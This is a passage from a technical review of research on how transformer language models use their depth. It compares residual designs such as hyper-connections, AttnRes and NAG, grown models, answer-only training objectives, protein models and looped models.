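The skipping and swapping results show that late layers in these designs depend more on one another and on their order. An effect counts as strong here if skipping a layer changes a later layer's update by more than 45 per cent. The skipping and swapping results are much better evidence of serial computation than the lower loss, which could also come from better averaging or easier training.

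This still doesn't show that the chains are longer. A layer in Full AttnRes can read the embedding directly, skipping every layer in between, so a model could have many strong links but only short chains. Wang and colleagues counted links between pairs of layers, and many separate pairs could produce the same percentage as one long sequence. In HC, removing a single later layer usually lowered accuracy on a science test only modestly, much as in pre-norm. In Full AttnRes, a broader range of layers mattered.

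Some of the other layer-level measurements are hard to compare across designs. Wang and colleagues found that the state changes direction more, and more unevenly, from layer to layer in HC and AttnRes than in pre-norm. But for AttnRes they measured the state after each layer had mixed earlier outputs, so two neighbouring layers that weighted the same outputs differently would show a large change of direction even if neither had computed anything new.

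The deeper HC and AttnRes models also assigned higher probability to the reference answers of maths and science tests, including GSM8K. But GSM8K solutions spell out their intermediate steps, so a better test would use questions with a known number of hops and a one-token answer, like Curth and colleagues' family stories. Wang and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so other researchers could run this test.

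### Cheaper versions and larger models

Both designs have variants that are easier to run at scale, but neither variant kept the steady benefit from depth. Block AttnRes saves memory by summing the outputs within each of eight blocks and letting later layers attend to the sums. Its loss was lowest at 20 layers (2.715) and rose to 2.730 at 32 layers.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. Until the first block is complete, a layer's only possible inputs are the embedding and the running sum of the current block, and in the trained models the running sum gets almost no weight. The first few layers therefore all read the embedding, and together they add only one serial step. Wang and colleagues say this affects 8 of the 32 layers. But with the block size they describe, the first block ends after eight sublayers, or four layers, so the loss of depth may be half as large.

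mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections), a variant of HC, makes training more stable by restricting how the streams mix. The entries of each mixing matrix are non-negative, and every row and column adds up to approximately 1, so mixing can't amplify the streams. It performed best at 24 layers. But repeated mixing of this kind pushes all the streams towards their average. Wang and colleagues measured how many distinct directions remain after all the mixing steps, on a scale from 1 to 4, and found 1.44 to 1.65 for mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 for HC.

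*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) seems to find the opposite problem. In a 28-layer model, the largest entry in each row of the trained mixing matrices was close to 1, so the streams hardly mixed at any one layer. The two findings are compatible. If each step keeps 95 per cent of each stream and replaces the rest with the average of all four, the largest entries are 0.96, but after 64 steps only 4 per cent of the original differences between the streams remain.

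Wang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison at 1.6 billion parameters, with 28, 40 and 54 layers. Full AttnRes still improved as it became deeper, but HC no longer showed a clear improvement. They suspect that HC needs a better-tuned learning rate, which they didn't search for at this size. At 500 million parameters, the widest HC model had already failed because its gradients exploded. The evidence that a new design helps models benefit from more layers is therefore stronger for Full AttnRes than for HC, and it comes from models far smaller than those in use.

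According to Wang and colleagues, two large models of 2026 use related designs. They cite Kimi K3 for the choice of about eight AttnRes blocks and DeepSeek V4 as an implementation of the HC family. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by that model's own developers, describes using Block AttnRes with blocks of four transformer layers. It gives a drawback of the full version, which is that a simple implementation stores three times as many intermediate results during training. Developers may choose such designs because they lower the loss or keep training stable, so their use in large models is not evidence that these models compose more.

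### Removing the effect of stream length

If late layers are weak because the residual stream has a large norm, a design in which the norm doesn't matter should strengthen them. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), at Zyphra, built one in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. They also give another reason why pre-norm layers have difficulty matching their output to the stream's norm. The norm can vary widely between tokens, but normalisation removes this information from the layer's input, so a layer can match its output to the average norm but not to that of the token it is processing.

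Their network, NAG, splits the stream into a length $\rho_l$ and a direction $\bar{R}_l$. Each layer writes an update $u_l$ perpendicular to the direction, and the network multiplies it by the current length:

$$R_{l+1} = \rho_l\,(\bar{R}_l + u_l).$$

An update of a given size now turns the stream by the same angle at layer 65 as at layer 5. Multiplying by $\rho_l$ alone didn't work at first. Early in training, a layer's output points largely along its input, so each layer multiplied the stream's length by some factor, and the length grew exponentially with depth. To prevent this, Figliolia and Millidge remove the part of each output that lies along the stream. They also let each layer learn how large an update to write and vary that size with the input.

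NAG reached a lower loss than ordinary transformers, and its advantage grew substantially with depth. The norm of the residual stream became up to 120 times as large in the ordinary models as in NAG. The norm-growth explanation predicts the growing advantage, so NAG supports it better than LayerNorm Scaling does. But NAG also changes the direction and control of the updates, which might account for part of the gain.

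A model may not need every layer even when all its layers influence the stream equally. Figliolia and Millidge also trained versions of NAG that skip a layer when the geometry of the stream indicates that the layer would contribute little. At skipping rates of about 20 to 25 per cent, these models matched the full-depth baseline for the same training compute, partly because skipping layers left compute for training on more tokens.

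### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

Training can also change how a fixed architecture uses its layers. Kapl and colleagues grew models from a few layers to full depth during training. At each stage they copied four layers near the middle of the network, inserted the copies there and continued training. The finished model has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start.

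The 1.7-billion-parameter model grown with the better method had the same loss on held-out text as the ordinary one, 1.96, but it scored 18.59 per cent instead of 13.75 on maths word problems and 47.34 instead of 34.84 on synthetic reasoning tasks. The grown models also had higher depth scores. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model reached nearly its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Pre-norm architecture therefore doesn't force a model to finish early. Models with the same loss can also differ in how they use depth.

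It is less clear that the grown models compute in longer chains, because later layers can contribute more to the answer without each one needing the previous layer's result. The grown models tolerated swaps of whole groups of middle layers better than the ordinary model did, which suggests that the order of these groups matters less. Wang and colleagues would take this tolerance as a sign that layers are interchangeable, while Kapl and colleagues describe it as a sign of reusable blocks.

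Csordás and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective. A language model normally learns to predict every token, including those of a question that nobody could guess in advance. They suspected that this uses up capacity, so they trained models of 244 million parameters on generated maths problems to predict either the whole text or only the answers. They used both a standard transformer and MoEUT, which reuses layers so that a skill learned for an early step is also available for a later one.

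Residual erasure tests up to which layer a model still depends on the information at a token. In this test, standard transformers used more of their layers on the answer when they had not been trained to predict the question. MoEUT did so even when it had been trained to predict the question, and the effect was clearer when it had not. Both designs were trained only on maths problems, and both used later layers for later steps of a calculation.

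The objective may have this effect for a reason besides capacity. When a model must predict the next token of the question, its top layers at that position have to prepare that prediction. Without this requirement, they can instead compute something the answer will need.

The models differed most on problems longer than those in training. The table gives their accuracy on one such set of long multiplications and divisions.

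| Model | Learned to predict the question | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Leaving the question out of the training objective helped both designs. Among models trained to predict the question, MoEUT used more of its depth than the other design but was less accurate, so using more depth didn't guarantee a better method. Csordás and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and the erasure results come from only four examples. The experiment also can't show that the objective explains Llama's weak late layers, because Llama differs from these models in size and data as well.

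### Models that never read natural text

Natural language itself might encourage shallow processing, since many of its words are easy to predict. Protein models can help test this because they learn from sequences built from about 20 kinds of amino acid instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* covers 26 models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in masked ones, and others learn by diffusion, reconstructing a sequence from a heavily corrupted version.

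Weak late layers appeared under all three training objectives, and in most families the pattern was clearer in larger models. In the largest ESM2 model, which has 15 billion parameters and was trained to fill in masked amino acids, many layers in the second half had little effect on the layers above them. The pattern therefore doesn't require natural text or left-to-right prediction. This makes an architectural cause more plausible, but it doesn't rule out training, because all the models still learned to recover missing parts of a sequence.

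ESM3, which works with both the sequences and the three-dimensional structures of proteins, is the main exception. Its early layers have the weakest effects, and its ability to predict the effects of mutations hardly improves over the first 60 per cent of the layers. Its internal states for a protein's sequence and structure are very similar in the same layers, then diverge. The early layers may therefore mainly convert the two kinds of input into a common form before the main computation starts.

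If this explanation is right, what a model has to learn can move the weak layers to another part of the stack. But structural input alone doesn't move them. DPLM2 also handles sequence and structure, and its weak layers are still the late ones. It started from a model trained only on sequences, and it uses one shared vocabulary for both kinds of input. Either of these may explain the difference.

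ProGen3 also has weak late layers, but the pattern doesn't become stronger in its larger versions. Each token in ProGen3 uses only part of the MLP weights, so this result fits Muhtar and colleagues' proposal that this kind of sparsity reduces the curse of depth.

### Running the same layers in a loop

A model that runs the same layers several times can take more serial steps without more parameters. Running a block of four layers eight times raises the limit from 4 to 32 serial layer steps, because each pass can use the result of the previous one. Csordás and colleagues point out that such models would solve the problem of fixed depth use if the architecture causes it, but would be fundamentally flawed if the pretraining objective does.

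Researchers usually judge whether a looped model uses its passes by stopping it early and measuring how much worse it gets. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, show that this measurement mixes several effects. They studied Sona, their own 542.8-million-parameter model for mathematical reasoning. It has 16 ordinary layers followed by two different blocks, each run four times. The passes through a block use the same weights, but each pass has a different learned marker for its place in the order of passes.

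| What runs after the ordinary layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| First block, once | 2.6426 |
| First block, eight times with the first pass's marker | 1.9595 |
| First block, eight times with four different markers | 1.9987 |
| Both blocks, four times each (the full model) | 1.2173 |

Stopping after one pass raises the loss by 1.4251. Running the first block eight times recovers 48 per cent of that increase. Adding the second block recovers most of the rest, and making the passes distinct recovers nothing. Dau and colleagues conclude that distinct passes within a block do not measurably improve quality, and that nearly half of depth's apparent benefit comes from the number of times the model writes to the residual stream. Two other checkpoints gave similar results.

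This doesn't show that serial steps are useless. By their description, each repeated pass receives the state that the previous pass produced, so running the first block eight times is still a chain of eight passes. The comparison changes only the markers. The 48 per cent could reflect either useful serial computation or an output step that works better on a stream that eight passes have written to, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

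There is direct evidence of a mismatch at the output step. When Dau and colleagues rescaled Sona's confidence with a single number at each stopping point, the gap fell from 1.4251 to 1.0599. Sona always ran all eight passes in training, so its output step never read an earlier state. After 1,000 further training steps with a varying number of passes, the share of the gap due to poor calibration fell from 29.9 to 5.1 per cent. That share hardly changed in a copy trained for equally long at a fixed depth. Sona is undertrained and solves few problems, so these results concern the probability it gives to reference solutions, not whether it can reason for longer.

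Huginn-0125, a public looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained throughout with a varying number of passes, and it does not have the calibration problem. It is also the only one of the five configurations Dau and colleagues examined in which each pass brings slightly different states closer together. If a pass halves the difference between two states, ten passes reduce it to about a thousandth. The state therefore changes less with each further pass. Such a loop adds serial steps, but the later ones act more like refinements than new stages of a calculation.
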